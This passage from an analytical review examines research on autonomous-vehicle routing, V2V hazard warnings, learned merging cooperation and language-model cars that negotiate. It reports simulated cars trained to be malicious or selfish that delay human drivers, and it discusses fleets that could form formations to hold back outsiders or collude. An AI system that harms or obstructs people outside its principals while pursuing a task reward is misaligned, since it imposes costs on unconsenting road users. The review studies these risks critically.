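The selfish cars redistributed travel time rather than causing net harm, because the total fell. The malicious cars did cause net harm, and they hurt themselves more than the humans, lengthening their own trips by over a third and the humans' by a twentieth. Malicious cars don't always slow themselves down, though. *RouteRL*, by Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), which describes the group's simulation software, reports that 40 malicious cars among 100 drivers on a small Cologne network arrived sooner and also delayed the humans.

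The strangest result is that cars rewarded for shortening everyone's trips made traffic 7% slower overall. The researchers take this as a sign that the behaviour is hard to learn. One likely reason is that each car's reward was averaged over all traffic within five minutes before or after its departure. A single car's choice barely changes that average, so the car gets almost no information about whether its choice helped. That would also explain why mixing everyone's travel time into a selfish reward helped human drivers so little.

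### Training that fails to settle

The selfish cars in Csömør's simulation learned to save time, but the Kraków group found that learners often fail to do so on a much simpler network. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers choosing between two routes. Drivers on the shorter route must give way to those on the longer one where the two meet. The best outcome is for everyone to take the shorter route, and the simulated humans did so, averaging 53.1 seconds per trip.

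When the researchers replaced one driver with a learning car, it quickly found the short route. They then replaced ten drivers and tested seven standard learning algorithms. Only two settled on the right answer, and they needed thousands of simulated days. The other five were still switching between routes after 8,000 days, which is more than 20 years of commuting. Under those five, trips averaged 67 to 72 seconds, and humans and autonomous cars were both worse off. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learners.

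The cars miscoordinate because each one learns from traffic that the other learners keep changing. When human drivers could also change routes, the two successful algorithms drifted to the worse equilibrium, and average trip times rose to 70 and 72 seconds.

This would matter to the public only if cars kept learning in real traffic. Psarou and colleagues argue that they would have to, because no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough. Their case for caution rests on a toy road network, and they don't show that any company trains its cars this way. A company could instead plan routes with conventional optimisation, or update them centrally and slowly.

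### Charging cars for the delay they cause

A better reward might help with both problems, the losses to human drivers and the training that doesn't settle. The idea is to penalise each car for the delay that it causes, so that it learns from its own effect on traffic rather than from an average over everybody. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, use the reward

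*r* = −*e* − β*m*

where *e* is the car's own travel time, *m* is its marginal cost, and β sets how much the marginal cost counts. A car with β = 0 is selfish. To find *m*, the researchers simulate the day again without that car, keep every other car's route the same, and add up the changes in the others' travel times.

Road A again has 20 cars on it. One more car would take 31 minutes on A and 32 on B, so a selfish car chooses A, saving itself one minute but adding one minute to each of the other 20 trips. If the car values other people's time at a tenth of its own (β = 0.1), the penalty for A becomes 31 + 0.1 × 20 = 33. The car then takes B, which adds one minute to its own trip and saves the others a total of 20 minutes. Any β above 0.05 is enough to change its choice here, so even a small weight on other people's time can do a lot of good.

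An earlier version of this reward solved the training problem on the two-route network. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), cars came close to the best outcome within a few hundred simulated days. With one common algorithm, human drivers' travel times fell from about 70 seconds to 51 or 52. But the short route on that network was best both for each car and for everyone together, so the cars never had to give anything up. On the road network of Saint-Arnoult in France, where individual and collective interests differ, six of ten autonomous cars gained and four lost. All 111 drivers together saved about five seconds out of 27,494, too little to distinguish from chance.

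The 2026 experiments by Psarou and colleagues are a harder test. They simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany, and 523 in Provins, France, with four possible routes for each trip. The simulated human drivers learned which routes to take for 300 days. Autonomous cars then replaced some of them and trained for 10,000 days while the remaining humans' habits stayed fixed. The researchers then measured travel times over another 100 days.

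Selfish autonomous cars increased human drivers' travel times in both towns, at every share of autonomous cars tested. In Ingolstadt, with 40% of the vehicles autonomous, the increase was 1.66%. The new reward, with β = 0.1, reduced that increase by a little over a third, to 1.06%.

The paper also reports that the autonomous cars do better when they are social, saving 3.79% compared with 3.74% under selfish routing. But each result comes from three runs, which varied by about 0.7 percentage points, so that difference is only about 0.1 standard errors. The test used for the Monaco experiment requires about 2.8 when comparing three runs with three. The improvement for human drivers passes, at about 4, but the gain for all traffic, from 0.50% to 0.88%, does not, at about 1.2. Psarou and colleagues say the pattern recurs across both towns and different shares of autonomous cars, which is some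 evidence for it. The safer conclusion is that a small β helped human drivers and did not measurably harm the autonomous cars.

### Why a larger weight backfires

In Ingolstadt, increasing the autonomous cars' concern for others beyond a small amount slowed traffic overall. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 improved human drivers' travel times by another 0.1 percentage points, but worsened the autonomous cars' times by 1.3 points and those of traffic as a whole by 0.5 points. Travel times for the autonomous cars and the whole system worsened again at β = 0.5. The autonomous cars were taking detours that added more to their own travel time than they saved everyone else.

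This is odd, because the formula shouldn't reward such detours. The simulation without the car is the same whichever route the car takes. So at β = 1, changing route changes a car's reward by exactly as much as it changes everyone's total travel time. At lower values, a car should accept a detour only if the others gain more than it loses. The cars must therefore have misjudged their effect, and the paper doesn't establish how.

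One possible explanation is that the cars all react at once. Suppose that 5 human drivers and 10 autonomous cars are on road A, which then takes 25 minutes. Each car delays 14 others by a minute, so with β = 1 an autonomous car's penalty for A is 25 + 14 = 39, compared with 32 for B. One car switching alone would reduce the total travel time, and the total is lowest if four switch. If all ten switch, the humans' trips fall to 15 minutes but the autonomous cars' rise to 32, and the total rises from 375 minutes to 395. With β = 0.1, the penalty for A is only 26.4, so the cars stay on A and the total remains 375. A larger β makes more cars switch at the same moment, and cars that learn separately have no way to agree on which four should go.

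Noise is another possible explanation. The marginal cost adds up small changes in the travel times of about a thousand vehicles, and removing one car can change which vehicle goes first at a junction several streets away. A larger β makes this sum a larger part of the reward. Either explanation would mean that the problem lies in the training and that better algorithms could make use of a larger β.

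The human drivers' reactions can't be the cause in Ingolstadt, because their habits were fixed. On real roads people would react, which would add the problem Yi and Wei describe to this one.

### Why it pays to stay selfish

Computing the marginal cost for every car takes many extra simulations (4.14 million in Ingolstadt), so Psarou and colleagues tried giving the social reward to only some of the autonomous cars. In most of these tests, they picked the cars whose route choices most affected total travel time. The table shows travel time saved compared with the period before autonomous cars, with β = 0.1 for the social cars.

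| Autonomous cars made social | Human drivers | Social cars | Selfish autonomous cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66% | – | +3.74% |
| 10%, chosen at random | −1.60% | +3.45% | +3.78% |
| 10% with the most effect | −1.50% | −0.18% | +4.21% |
| 40% with the most effect | −1.25% | +3.30% | +4.10% |
| 50% with the most effect | −1.17% | +3.51% | +4.05% |
| All | −1.06% | +3.79% | – |

When the 10% of cars with the most effect were social, they were 0.18% slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the selfish autonomous cars saved 4.21%. The selfish cars did better than when every car was selfish, because they could use the road space that the social cars gave up.

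The same thing happens on roads A and B. If two selfish cars join the 20 on A, both take 32 minutes. If one of the two is social instead and takes B, it still takes 32 minutes, but the selfish car now takes 31 on A. The social car's choice shortens the trip for every car on A, including the selfish one.

The gap of more than four points overstates what a typical car would give up. The social cars in that test had the most to sacrifice because their routes mattered most, and we don't know how much they would have saved by being selfish. When the researchers chose the 10% at random, the social cars saved 3.45% and the selfish ones 3.78%, a gap well within the variation between runs. Still, the social cars saved less than the selfish ones in every mixed test. A passenger who could choose the setting would pick selfish, and so would a company that expected its competitors to be social. This makes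 the marginal-cost reward hard to sustain voluntarily, even if everyone would accept it as a universal rule.

### Who loses, and whether 1% matters

The losses fall on drivers who were already using the routes that the autonomous cars choose. In Csömör, the losses varied widely with where people started and where they were going, and some human drivers even gained. An average loss of 0.70% can therefore include people who lose several times as much. The loss also depends on the size of the fleet. On a Manhattan network in *RouteRL*, Akman and colleagues found that the advantage of autonomous cars over human drivers shrank when their share rose from 12.5% to 20%, so the first passengers may benefit most.

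A loss of 1.66% adds about 30 seconds to a 30-minute commute. Nobody would notice that amid ordinary day-to-day variation, and a field trial would have to be very large to detect it. Over 220 working days with two trips a day, it adds up to a little over three and a half hours a year for each driver. With β = 0.1, the total would be about two hours and twenty minutes.

The case for ignoring such losses is that others gain more. In Ingolstadt, the selfish cars saved about three minutes for every two that human drivers lost. People also have no right to last year's travel times. If 40% of drivers bought a better navigation app, the rest might lose just as much, and hardly anyone would call that collusion. The figures are also small enough that effects missing from the simulations could outweigh them. For example, the simulations fix the number of trips, so they leave out any traffic that robotaxis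 add by driving empty between passengers.

The case for taking them seriously is that the loss falls on the same group every day, whereas ordinary delays fall on different drivers on different days. The people affected can avoid it only by becoming fleet customers. They also get nothing in return, although a planner could in principle charge fleets for the delay and spend the money on the roads. Since a weight of 0.1 removed a third of the loss in Ingolstadt without measurably disadvantaging the autonomous cars, an operator would need a good reason not to use a similar weight.

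Operators who only look for quick routes are doing what every driver does, and delays of around 1% seem a weak basis for treating them as wrongdoers. A fleet that accepted longer trips for its own cars in order to slow other people down would be different. That behaviour slowed human drivers by more than 5% in Csömör, and a sensible operator would have no innocent reason to route cars that way.

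## Hazard warnings when only some cars receive them

In *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety*, Liu, Brown and Paarporn (2026) prove that accidents can become more frequent as more cars receive V2V hazard warnings, even though the cars sending the warnings report accidents truthfully and have nothing to gain by doing so. The result is a theorem about a simplified road and doesn't come from traffic data. The papers it builds on come from the same group at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs.

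Gould and Brown, in *Information Design Under Uncertainty for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication*, suggest that drivers who are used to being warned of every accident may assume the road is safe when they get no warning, and drive less carefully.

### The drivers and their choices

Liu and colleagues take most of their model from *On Partial Adoption of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Gould and Brown, 2022). In the model, a very large number of drivers use a single road where there may be an accident. Each driver chooses to drive carefully or carelessly (the papers say "recklessly"). Careful drivers avoid any accident but lose time for nothing if the road is clear. Careless drivers save that time but run into the accident if there is one.

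| Cost to the driver | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 1 |
| Careless | *r* (more than 1) | 0 |

A driver who thinks an accident has probability *P* expects a loss of 1 − *P* from driving carefully and *rP* from driving carelessly. Careless driving has the smaller expected loss when *P* is below 1/(1 + *r*), which is 25% if *r* = 3.

A share *y* of the drivers have V2V. If an accident happens, the system detects it with probability *q*, which can rise with *y* because more cars are there to notice. The designer then decides how often to show a detected accident to the equipped drivers. Call that probability *s*. There are no false alarms, so a driver who sees a warning is certain of the accident and drives carefully. For an equipped driver who sees no warning, the probability of an accident is

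*P*(1 − *sq*) / (1 − *Psq*)

If *P* is 30% and the system reports 80% of accidents, the chance of an accident ahead when an equipped driver receives no warning is about 8%. The driver is right to be reassured, because the lack of a warning is evidence of a clear road. Drivers without the system have only the general figure of 30%.

The accident probability itself depends on how people drive. Let *p*(*d*) be the probability of an accident when a share *d* of drivers are careless. If *d*₀ is that share when no warning appears and *d*₁ the share when one does, then

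*P* = (1 − *W*) · *p*(*d*₀) + *W* · *p*(*d*₁)

where *W* = *Psq* is the probability that a warning appears. This equation is the correction that Liu and colleagues make to the earlier model. Gould and Brown averaged the two shares and then worked out one accident probability from the average, although the two kinds of behaviour never occur at the same moment. Both versions give the same answer when *p*(*d*) is a straight line, as it is in the example below.

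As in a congestion game, the road is in equilibrium when no driver would gain by changing only their own behavior. Here, the accident probability that drivers respond to must also match the one their driving produces. Each driver ignores the danger they add for others when choosing how to drive.

### Accidents at 50% and 90% adoption

Gould and Brown illustrate their model with *r* = 3, *p*(*d*) = 0.1 + 0.3*d* and *q* = 0.9*y*. The accident probability *p*(*d*) is therefore 10% if everyone is careful and 40% if everyone is careless. These probabilities are far too high for a real road, but they make the mechanism easy to follow.

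Without warnings, half the drivers are careless. That puts the accident probability at 25%, where neither way of driving is cheaper than the other.

Now suppose half the cars have V2V and the designer shows every detected accident. Equipped drivers who see no warning all become careless. This makes the road more dangerous for unequipped drivers, who take more care until only about one in nine is still careless. Their caution exactly offsets the equipped drivers' carelessness, so the accident probability stays at 25%.

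At 90% adoption, the unequipped drivers are all careful, but there are too few of them to make up for everyone else. When no warning appears, 90% of drivers are careless and *p*(*d*₀) is 0.37. When one appears, nobody is careless and *p*(*d*₁) is 0.1. The system detects 81% of accidents, so

*P* = (1 − 0.81*P*) × 0.37 + 0.81*P* × 0.1

which gives *P* = 0.37 / 1.2187, or 30.4%. Nobody has a reason to change. Unwarned equipped drivers face a risk of 7.7%, well below the 25% at which care starts to pay, and unequipped drivers face 30.4%, which is above it.

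| | No warnings | 50% equipped | 90% equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless drivers when no warning appears | 50% | 56% | 90% |
| Careless drivers when a warning appears | – | 6% | 0% |
| Accident probability | 25% | 25% | 30.4% |
| Drivers who run into an accident | 12.5% | 8.3% | 5.2% |

The accident probability starts to rise at about 57% adoption, the point at which all the remaining unequipped drivers have become careful. It reaches 31.5% when every car has V2V, so in this example the harm persists even when no unequipped drivers are left.

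The equipped drivers are not colluding. They receive the same true information, and each decides separately how to drive. Each would make the same decision without knowing about the others, and the harm comes from the combined effect of their decisions.

### More accidents, but fewer drivers caught in them

The claim that warnings make the road less safe needs qualifying. In the last row of the table, calculated from the model's equations, accidents are more frequent at 90% adoption, but the share of drivers who run into one falls by more than half because most equipped drivers get a warning in time. The average cost per driver also falls, from 0.75 to 0.23. In *Information Design for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication*, the journal version of their study, Gould and Brown point out that a policy that reduces accidents can raise the total cost to drivers, and vice versa.

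The unequipped drivers' cost also falls slightly, from 0.75 to 0.70, but this is an oddity of the cost table. Careful drivers in the model never get hurt, so more accidents only mean that their caution is wasted less often. On a real road, a careless driver can hit a careful one. The table also leaves out the people in the original accident and counts only those who run into it afterwards. Unequipped drivers might well be worse off in a model that counted all these people, but we can't use this one to estimate by how much.

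### What the theorem requires

Liu and colleagues prove that, for some values of *r*, *p* and *q* and some fixed *s*, the equilibrium accident probability rises with adoption over some range. They assume that all warnings are true, that *r* is more than 1, and that neither *p* nor *q* falls as its argument grows. The theorem doesn't show that the effect is typical.

They also prove that accidents can become more frequent only when every unequipped driver is already careful. In their example, if the designer shows 35% of detected accidents, their equations give an accident probability of 23.0% at low adoption and only 23.5% when every car is equipped.

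Warnings do reduce accidents, compared with never warning, if everyone who sees no warning would drive carelessly anyway. Silence then can't make anybody less careful, and each warning adds some caution. Liu and colleagues show that this is possible only if

*r* < (1 − *p*(0)) / *p*(1)

In the example above, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 and *r* is 3, so no level of adoption would make the warnings reduce accidents. The condition is easier to meet where accidents are rare or mild. If the accident probability were one in a thousand even with everyone driving carelessly, *r* could be nearly 1,000.

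On a very dangerous road, everybody drives carefully without being warned, so warnings can only make drivers less careful. In an example from Gould and Brown, where an accident is 20 times as bad as needless caution, showing every warning raises the accident probability from 10% to 14%, although the example also includes some false alarms.

### Choosing when to warn

The proposed remedy is to let the designer choose *s* to suit the level of adoption. Liu and colleagues prove that if the designer picks the value with the fewest accidents, more adoption never makes accidents more frequent. The best choice is always to show either no warnings or all of them. In their example, showing none is best until about 79% of cars have V2V, and showing all is best after that. At full adoption, the accident probability is 21.2%, compared with 23.0% without warnings.

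Showing drivers only some of the warnings can lead to more accidents than showing all of them or none. In the earlier example with 90% adoption, the accident probability is 25% with no warnings and 30.4% with all of them, but Gould and Brown calculate that it is 33% when drivers see about 40% of them. At that level, some drivers feel safe enough to be careless when they see no warning, and too few of them get a warning when they need it.

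The obvious objection to withholding warnings is that someone would let a driver approach a wreck after the driver's own car had received a true message about it. It would be hard to explain to an injured driver that the warning was held back to keep other people careful. The objection is stronger because, in the model, withholding warnings at 90% adoption raises the share of drivers who run into an accident from 5.2% to 12.5%.

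One defence of the policy is that a designer who shows no warnings, and says so, has only delayed the launch of a feature. Drivers would know that the lack of a warning told them nothing about hazards, and would keep their old habits. But the policy has to be public. If equipped drivers in the example believed they were getting every warning while the designer secretly showed none, they would all be careless all the time, and the accident probability would reach 37%. Gould and Brown do not settle how much people would trust a system that they knew might withhold information.

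The designer still has to know how dangerous the road is and what drivers believe about it. Gould and Brown's work on uncertainty identifies the worst case to guard against when either is unknown. If the designer doesn't know the danger, the worst case is the most dangerous road that the evidence allows. If the designer doesn't know what drivers believe, the worst case is that they underestimate the danger as much as possible.

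To improve the warnings themselves, *Know What, Know Why* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using roadside cameras to tell drivers what the hazard is and why it has arisen, and to show them a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle. In simulations, this reduced unnecessary braking and improved traffic flow. The proposal addresses excessive caution after a warning, not the problem in the model, which is that drivers who receive no warning aren't cautious enough.

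### Estimates and field tests

However, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, estimates that two V2V features could reduce crashes. One is for crossing an intersection and the other is for turning left across oncoming traffic. According to NHTSA's *V2V Communications Factsheet*, they could prevent 400,000 to 600,000 crashes and save 780 to 1,080 lives a year if every vehicle in the country had them.

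Those figures are the high end of a much wider range. Gardner Web's *NHTSA Outlines Progress Hurdles for Connected Car Rules* gives the agency's full estimate as 25,000 to 592,000 crashes and 49 to 1,083 deaths prevented. Route Fifty's *The drive toward vehicle communications picks up speed* (2014) reports that NHTSA called the estimate "very preliminary" and that the left-turn feature works only if the driver uses the turn signal.

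The best field evidence comes from a test in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with about 2,800 equipped vehicles. Nodine, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, followed 127 people who drove cars with built-in V2V for six months each and 293 who used add-on devices for a year. The systems gave valid alerts in real conflicts between vehicles, but they also gave nuisance warnings in normal driving. Because so few cars were equipped, the test could show little about how the number of crashes changes when most drivers rely on warnings.

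Engineers usually expect the benefits to grow with adoption. In MIT Technology Review's *US Tests Whether Consumers Like Car to Car Communications*, a General Motors representative says that the technology won't help much if only a few cars nearby have it. In the model, too, a few equipped cars make little difference to the accident rate, but as more cars are equipped, the rate can rise before it falls, or never fall.

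### Where the model and the estimates part

The disagreement is mostly about how people drive when no warning appears. NHTSA's factsheet applies a percentage reduction to the crashes that happen now, which doesn't account for drivers becoming less careful. In the model, they become less careful as soon as that benefits them. *Rationality and Behavior Feedback in a Model of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Gould and Brown, 2023) shows that this doesn't require drivers to calculate probabilities. Drivers who only choose between trusting the warnings completely and ignoring them reach the same equilibrium. The harm occurs only if careless driving makes accidents more likely. When Gould and Brown fix the accident probability in advance, more information never raises the total cost to drivers.

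Careless driving clearly causes accidents, but it is much less certain that drivers respond to the absence of a warning as strongly as they do in the model, where every equipped driver switches from careful to careless at the same threshold. Speed limits and habits also affect how real people drive, and many will forget that the system is there. If drivers responded gradually, the warnings might have a net benefit.

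The kind of warning also matters. The Ann Arbor systems alerted drivers to a particular vehicle they might hit within seconds, while the model is about accidents somewhere on the road. Drivers can infer less about the road ahead from the absence of a collision alert, so they have less reason to relax. The timing in the model is also loose, because a warning follows an accident, but the caution it produces lowers the probability of an accident in the same equation. Liu and colleagues interpret this part of the equation as the risk of further accidents.

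To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the same drivers' speeds and following distances before they had V2V and afterward, when no warning is showing. If there is no difference, drivers are not becoming more careless, as the proposed mechanism requires. If they do drive faster or closer, the size of the change would indicate whether the warnings prevent more crashes than the extra carelessness causes.

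Autonomous cars could avoid the problem, because their designers can make them drive just as carefully when no warning arrives. But a car trained only to balance its own travel time against its own crashes would learn to speed up when it received no warning, because the road is then more likely to be clear. Resnick, Kulikov and Cho (2018), in *Vehicle Communication Strategies for Simulated Highway Driving*, found that communication helped simulated self-driving cars most in adverse conditions.

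## Learned cooperation at merges and junctions

A driver joining a highway has a few seconds to find a gap, and whether there is one depends on the cars alongside. Connected cars can learn to make room together, but this may slow down other drivers who never agreed to it. All the evidence below comes from simulation.

### A reward that counts other drivers

In an early experiment, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, rewarded cars partly for how well other road users were doing. They borrowed a measure from psychology, social value orientation, which expresses a person's concern for others as an angle φ. A car's total reward is

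*R* = *r* cos φ + *r*′ sin φ

where *r* is the reward for its own driving and *r*′ is the reward for everyone else's. At φ = 0 the car is selfish, and at 90° it cares only about others. Dividing by cos φ shows that the others' reward counts tan φ times as much as the car's own, so tan φ has the same role as λ in the earlier example of three road users at a junction.

The others' reward has one part for autonomous cars and one for human drivers:

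*r*′ = *R*(autonomous) sin θ + *R*(human) cos θ

At θ = 45°, each autonomous car gives the two groups equal weight. At 90°, it gives weight only to itself and the other autonomous cars, and none to human drivers.

A car's own reward depends on how far and fast it travels, with a penalty for changes in acceleration. The part of the reward that covers human drivers adds up a measure such as each driver's speed, giving less weight to drivers who are further away. The cars also get a bonus when the merging car gets onto the highway. Toghi and colleagues say this bonus has ten times the impact of the other terms, so the cars mainly learned to make merges succeed. Delays to drivers further back had little effect on what the cars learned.

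### The merging experiment

The simulated highway has four autonomous cars and 20 human-driven ones. Another car approaches on a ramp at about 24 metres per second (86 km/h). No car can stop, so if the merging car finds no gap, it hits the barrier at the end of the ramp. The autonomous cars share what they observe by V2V but don't tell one another what they plan to do. Each repeatedly chooses to speed up, slow down, change lanes left or right, or do nothing.

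The researchers trained the cars in turns. One car learned for a few steps while the others' software stayed fixed, and then the others received a copy of what it had learned. This reduces the problem that destabilized the route-choice experiments, where the learners kept changing the traffic they were all learning from. It also means all four cars run the same software, like a fleet. The researchers then tested the cars in 2,000 new runs.

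| What the autonomous cars valued | Merging car | Failed merges |
|---|---|---|
| Only themselves | Human-driven | Most |
| Themselves and other autonomous cars | Human-driven | Most |
| Only themselves | Autonomous | More than a third |
| Everyone, but only one car did so | Human-driven | 74.4% |
| Everyone | Human-driven | 12.2% |

The difference between one altruistic car and four is far too large to be due to chance. But the researchers designed the scenario so that no autonomous car could make room alone, and they avoided starting positions that made the merge too easy or impossible. The experiment shows that cars can learn a joint manoeuvre when they need one, but not how often they would need it. In the proving-ground test of V2V negotiation, one car slowing down was enough. The 12.2% also depends on the set-up, since other tests in the paper, which gave the cars different information,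 had failure rates from 1.7% to 5.0%.

Toghi and colleagues call these groups of cars alliances, although the cars never propose or agree to anything. In one run they describe, a car they call the guide brakes and then moves left, which opens a space for the merging car. The other autonomous cars speed up, which uses more energy. After the merge, the guide finds a human driver blocking its new lane and moves back to the right. The coordination comes from the cars' common training and shared observations. It is only partly emergent, because the researchers specified that the merge should succeed and the cars learned how to achieve this in training.

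When autonomous cars were rewarded for helping one another but not humans, most of a human driver's attempts to merge failed, as they did when each car was rewarded only for its own outcome. This is weak evidence of collusion, because the paper doesn't establish that the cooperating cars were worse for the human than the selfish ones. It does show that cars that cooperate with one another won't necessarily cooperate with humans if their reward leaves humans out.

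### How the simulated humans drive

The human drivers in the simulation follow a standard formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead:

acceleration = 3 × [1 − (*v* / 25)⁴ − (*d*\* / *d*)²]

Here *v* is the driver's speed in metres per second, 25 is the speed they want, *d* is the gap in front and *d*\* is the gap they want. When the driver and the car in front travel at the same speed, *d*\* is one metre plus the distance covered in half a second. A second rule lets drivers change lane if they gain enough and don't force the car behind to brake too hard. The drivers also vary in how much they consider others, and this variation is based on data from a laboratory experiment with people.

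Simulated drivers that follow a formula are easy to control. If an autonomous car slows to 20 metres per second, the formula makes the driver behind it slow to the same speed and settle about 14 metres back. If a second autonomous car drives alongside the first, the driver can't get past. A real driver might tailgate or overtake on the shoulder, or might learn that autonomous cars always give way and start cutting in front of them. The simulated drivers' half-second gap is much shorter than the two seconds that driving instructors commonly recommend, which probably makes the simulated merges harder than real ones.

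Toghi and colleagues acknowledge that their model of human drivers is conservative and limited. To check whether merges failed because the merging driver was too timid, they repeated the test with an autonomous merging car that takes more risks. That car still failed to merge more than a third of the time when the cars around it were selfish. Timidity alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, but we still don't know how the drivers being slowed down would react.

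### When guiding becomes obstructing

The design includes slowing down human drivers. In the paper's opening illustration, two autonomous cars take up a formation to hold back one human driver so that another can reach an exit. Police sometimes do the same with a rolling roadblock. ETSI's preparatory study lets only parties with special permission send messages that command other vehicles, but two cars driving side by side can force the driver behind them to slow down without sending any message.

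Suppose a formation holds traffic at 20 metres per second instead of 25 for six seconds. Each driver behind it loses 30 metres, a delay of 1.2 seconds at the original speed, or 12 seconds in total for ten drivers. If the merging driver would otherwise have waited 15 seconds on the ramp, the manoeuvre saves three seconds overall, but if the wait would have been only five seconds, it adds seven seconds to the total delay. Preventing a crash would justify a much longer delay.

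Whether opening a gap counts as collusion also depends on who is merging. If the merging car is from outside the fleet, the autonomous cars gain nothing, so this isn't collusion as defined here, even though the drivers behind lose time. If it belongs to the fleet, the fleet gains at the expense of outsiders. The traffic behind looks the same in both cases, so an observer would have to watch many merges to find out whether the cars open gaps for everybody.

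Toghi and colleagues anticipate the complaint that a whole line of vehicles slows down for one. They reply that both humans and autonomous cars travelled further on average than they did among selfish cars, and that the slowdown affects only a limited number of vehicles. However, the drivers immediately behind the guide could still lose distance even if the average rises. Crashes were also much more common among the selfish cars, and a crashed car stops covering distance, so some of the gain may come from avoiding crashes rather than from smoother traffic. A fairer test would follow the drivers behind the guide and compare their journeys with ones in which the merging car found a gap without help.

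A formation would be hard to defend as guidance if it lasted longer than the merge needed, appeared when nobody was merging, or formed only for the fleet's own cars. The simulated cars already had the information to discriminate, because their software labels each neighbour as human-driven or autonomous. Failed merges were 5.0% without this label and 3.8% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The label helps predict how a neighbour will drive, but a car with a different reward could use it to choose which cars to hold back.

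### Platoons

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under joint control. It frees road space for other drivers, but it can block those trying to join the highway from a ramp as it passes. Ten cars, each five metres long and travelling at 25 metres per second, take up 162.5 metres in a platoon with half-second gaps, compared with 500 metres with two-second gaps.

A car on the ramp at 20 metres per second would need 32.5 seconds to let the whole platoon pass, but if the ramp is 200 metres long, the car reaches the end in ten. The 12.5-metre gaps are too short for a human driver to enter safely, so the platoon has to open a wider one.

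In another of Toghi and colleagues' illustrations, a car has to cross a platoon to reach an exit, and two of the platoon's cars slow down while two speed up to open a gap. If only the rear half of the ten-car platoon slows by two metres per second, adding 25 metres to a gap takes 12.5 seconds, which is too long for the car on the ramp. If the front half also speeds up by two metres per second, it takes 6.25 seconds. Joint control therefore makes a platoon better at either letting cars in or keeping them out, depending on what its operator chooses.

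### Cars that negotiate in English

Toghi and colleagues' cars could not ask for a gap. *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment in which large language models controlled simulated cars and sent each other messages in English. The conference version, *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), renames the method but reports the same success and collision rates in the main experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

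Each car makes a decision every half second of simulated driving. A fixed program describes in text what the car can see, including the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The language model reads this description and any messages from the past two seconds. It writes out its reasoning, then produces a driving command, such as "stop" or "speed up", and a message. Conventional software carries out the command, and connected cars within range receive the message at their next step.

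There are six scenarios. In three of them, the danger is out of sight:

- A car overtakes a broken-down truck and can't see what is coming.
- A car turns left across traffic hidden by a line of trucks.
- A car crosses on green while another runs the red light.

In each of these, a vehicle with a better view can send a warning. In the other three, the plans of two connected cars conflict because one would overtake into the other's path, merge in front of it or cross its lane to reach an exit.

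The cars learn by changing the notes they read before driving, while the language models stay the same. If poor cooperation causes a collision or a car gets stuck, the cars hold a debriefing. Each car reviews four moments from the run, and the software favours moments that probably mattered. For example, a moment one second before a crash that the car helped to cause gets a weight of 18, compared with 3 for an uneventful moment with other cars nearby. One car then proposes a strategy for the whole group, the others revise it, and each car summarises its own part for future runs. Training lasts up to 60 runs per scenario.

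A car receives +1 for reaching its destination in time, −1 for a collision and 0 for running out of time. The aim is to maximise the total reward of the communicating cars. Cui and colleagues treat all other vehicles as part of the surroundings, so the group is penalised for hitting one but not for delaying one.

### What the messages added

The table gives the percentage of cars that succeeded, followed by the percentage that crashed. The rest ran out of time. The "Best silent learner" column shows the silent learning method with the highest success rate in each scenario. In silent methods, each car learns from its own mistakes without a group debriefing.

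| Scenario | Untrained, silent | Untrained, with messages | Best silent learner | CoopReflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, hidden danger | 0.0 / 93.3 | 4.4 / 91.1 | 4.4 / 62.0 | 94.4 / 1.1 |
| Another car runs a red light | 6.7 / 93.3 | 38.9 / 60.0 | 6.7 / 93.3 | 93.3 / 0.0 |
| Left turn, hidden danger | 6.7 / 93.3 | 14.4 / 85.6 | 35.6 / 64.4 | 92.2 / 6.7 |
| Overtaking, negotiated | 7.2 / 89.9 | 11.7 / 87.8 | 36.7 / 32.8 | 95.6 / 3.3 |
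| Highway merge | 0.0 / 100.0 | 32.8 / 67.2 | 84.4 / 15.0 | 93.3 / 6.7 |
| Highway exit | 66.1 / 33.3 | 46.7 / 53.3 | 67.2 / 32.8 | 81.1 / 18.3 |

Messages help when one vehicle can see a danger that another can't, such as someone running a red light, because the second vehicle has no other way to detect it. But being able to send messages wasn't enough, because untrained cars either failed to send what the others needed or received a sensible warning and drove on anyway.

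The benefit is much less certain on the highway. CoopReflect's success rate is 8.9 percentage points higher than the best silent learner's for merging and 13.9 points higher for exiting. But each figure is an average over three training runs that varied widely, so the differences are only about 0.6 and 1.0 standard errors, while the test used for the earlier experiments requires about 2.8. When the researchers arranged the merging traffic at random, one silent method succeeded 91.1% of the time and CoopReflect 75.5%, although that gap may also be due to chance.

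It's also unclear how much of CoopReflect's success comes from the messages, because Cui and colleagues never tested it without them. A debriefing could settle in advance who should give way, and the cars might then not need to communicate on the road. In the Monaco experiment, colluders did almost as well without their message module. To find out whether the same is true of CoopReflect, researchers would have to debrief the cars and then test them without messages.

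For highway merges and exits, Cui and colleagues report that the simpler methods generally did better without messages. They suggest that poorly learned messages act as noise. The negotiating cars also had help that real traffic might not provide. A mediator program let only one car send a message at a time, and the researchers decided in advance which car would begin.

### A smaller and faster model

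The language models take about ten seconds to make a decision that covers half a second of driving. To speed this up, the researchers trained a much smaller model, DistilGPT2, to imitate the debriefed cars' decisions in successful runs. It takes between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds on average, depending on the scenario. This is just fast enough, not counting message delays. A single small model handled all six dangerous scenarios, with success rates from 83.3% to 100%.

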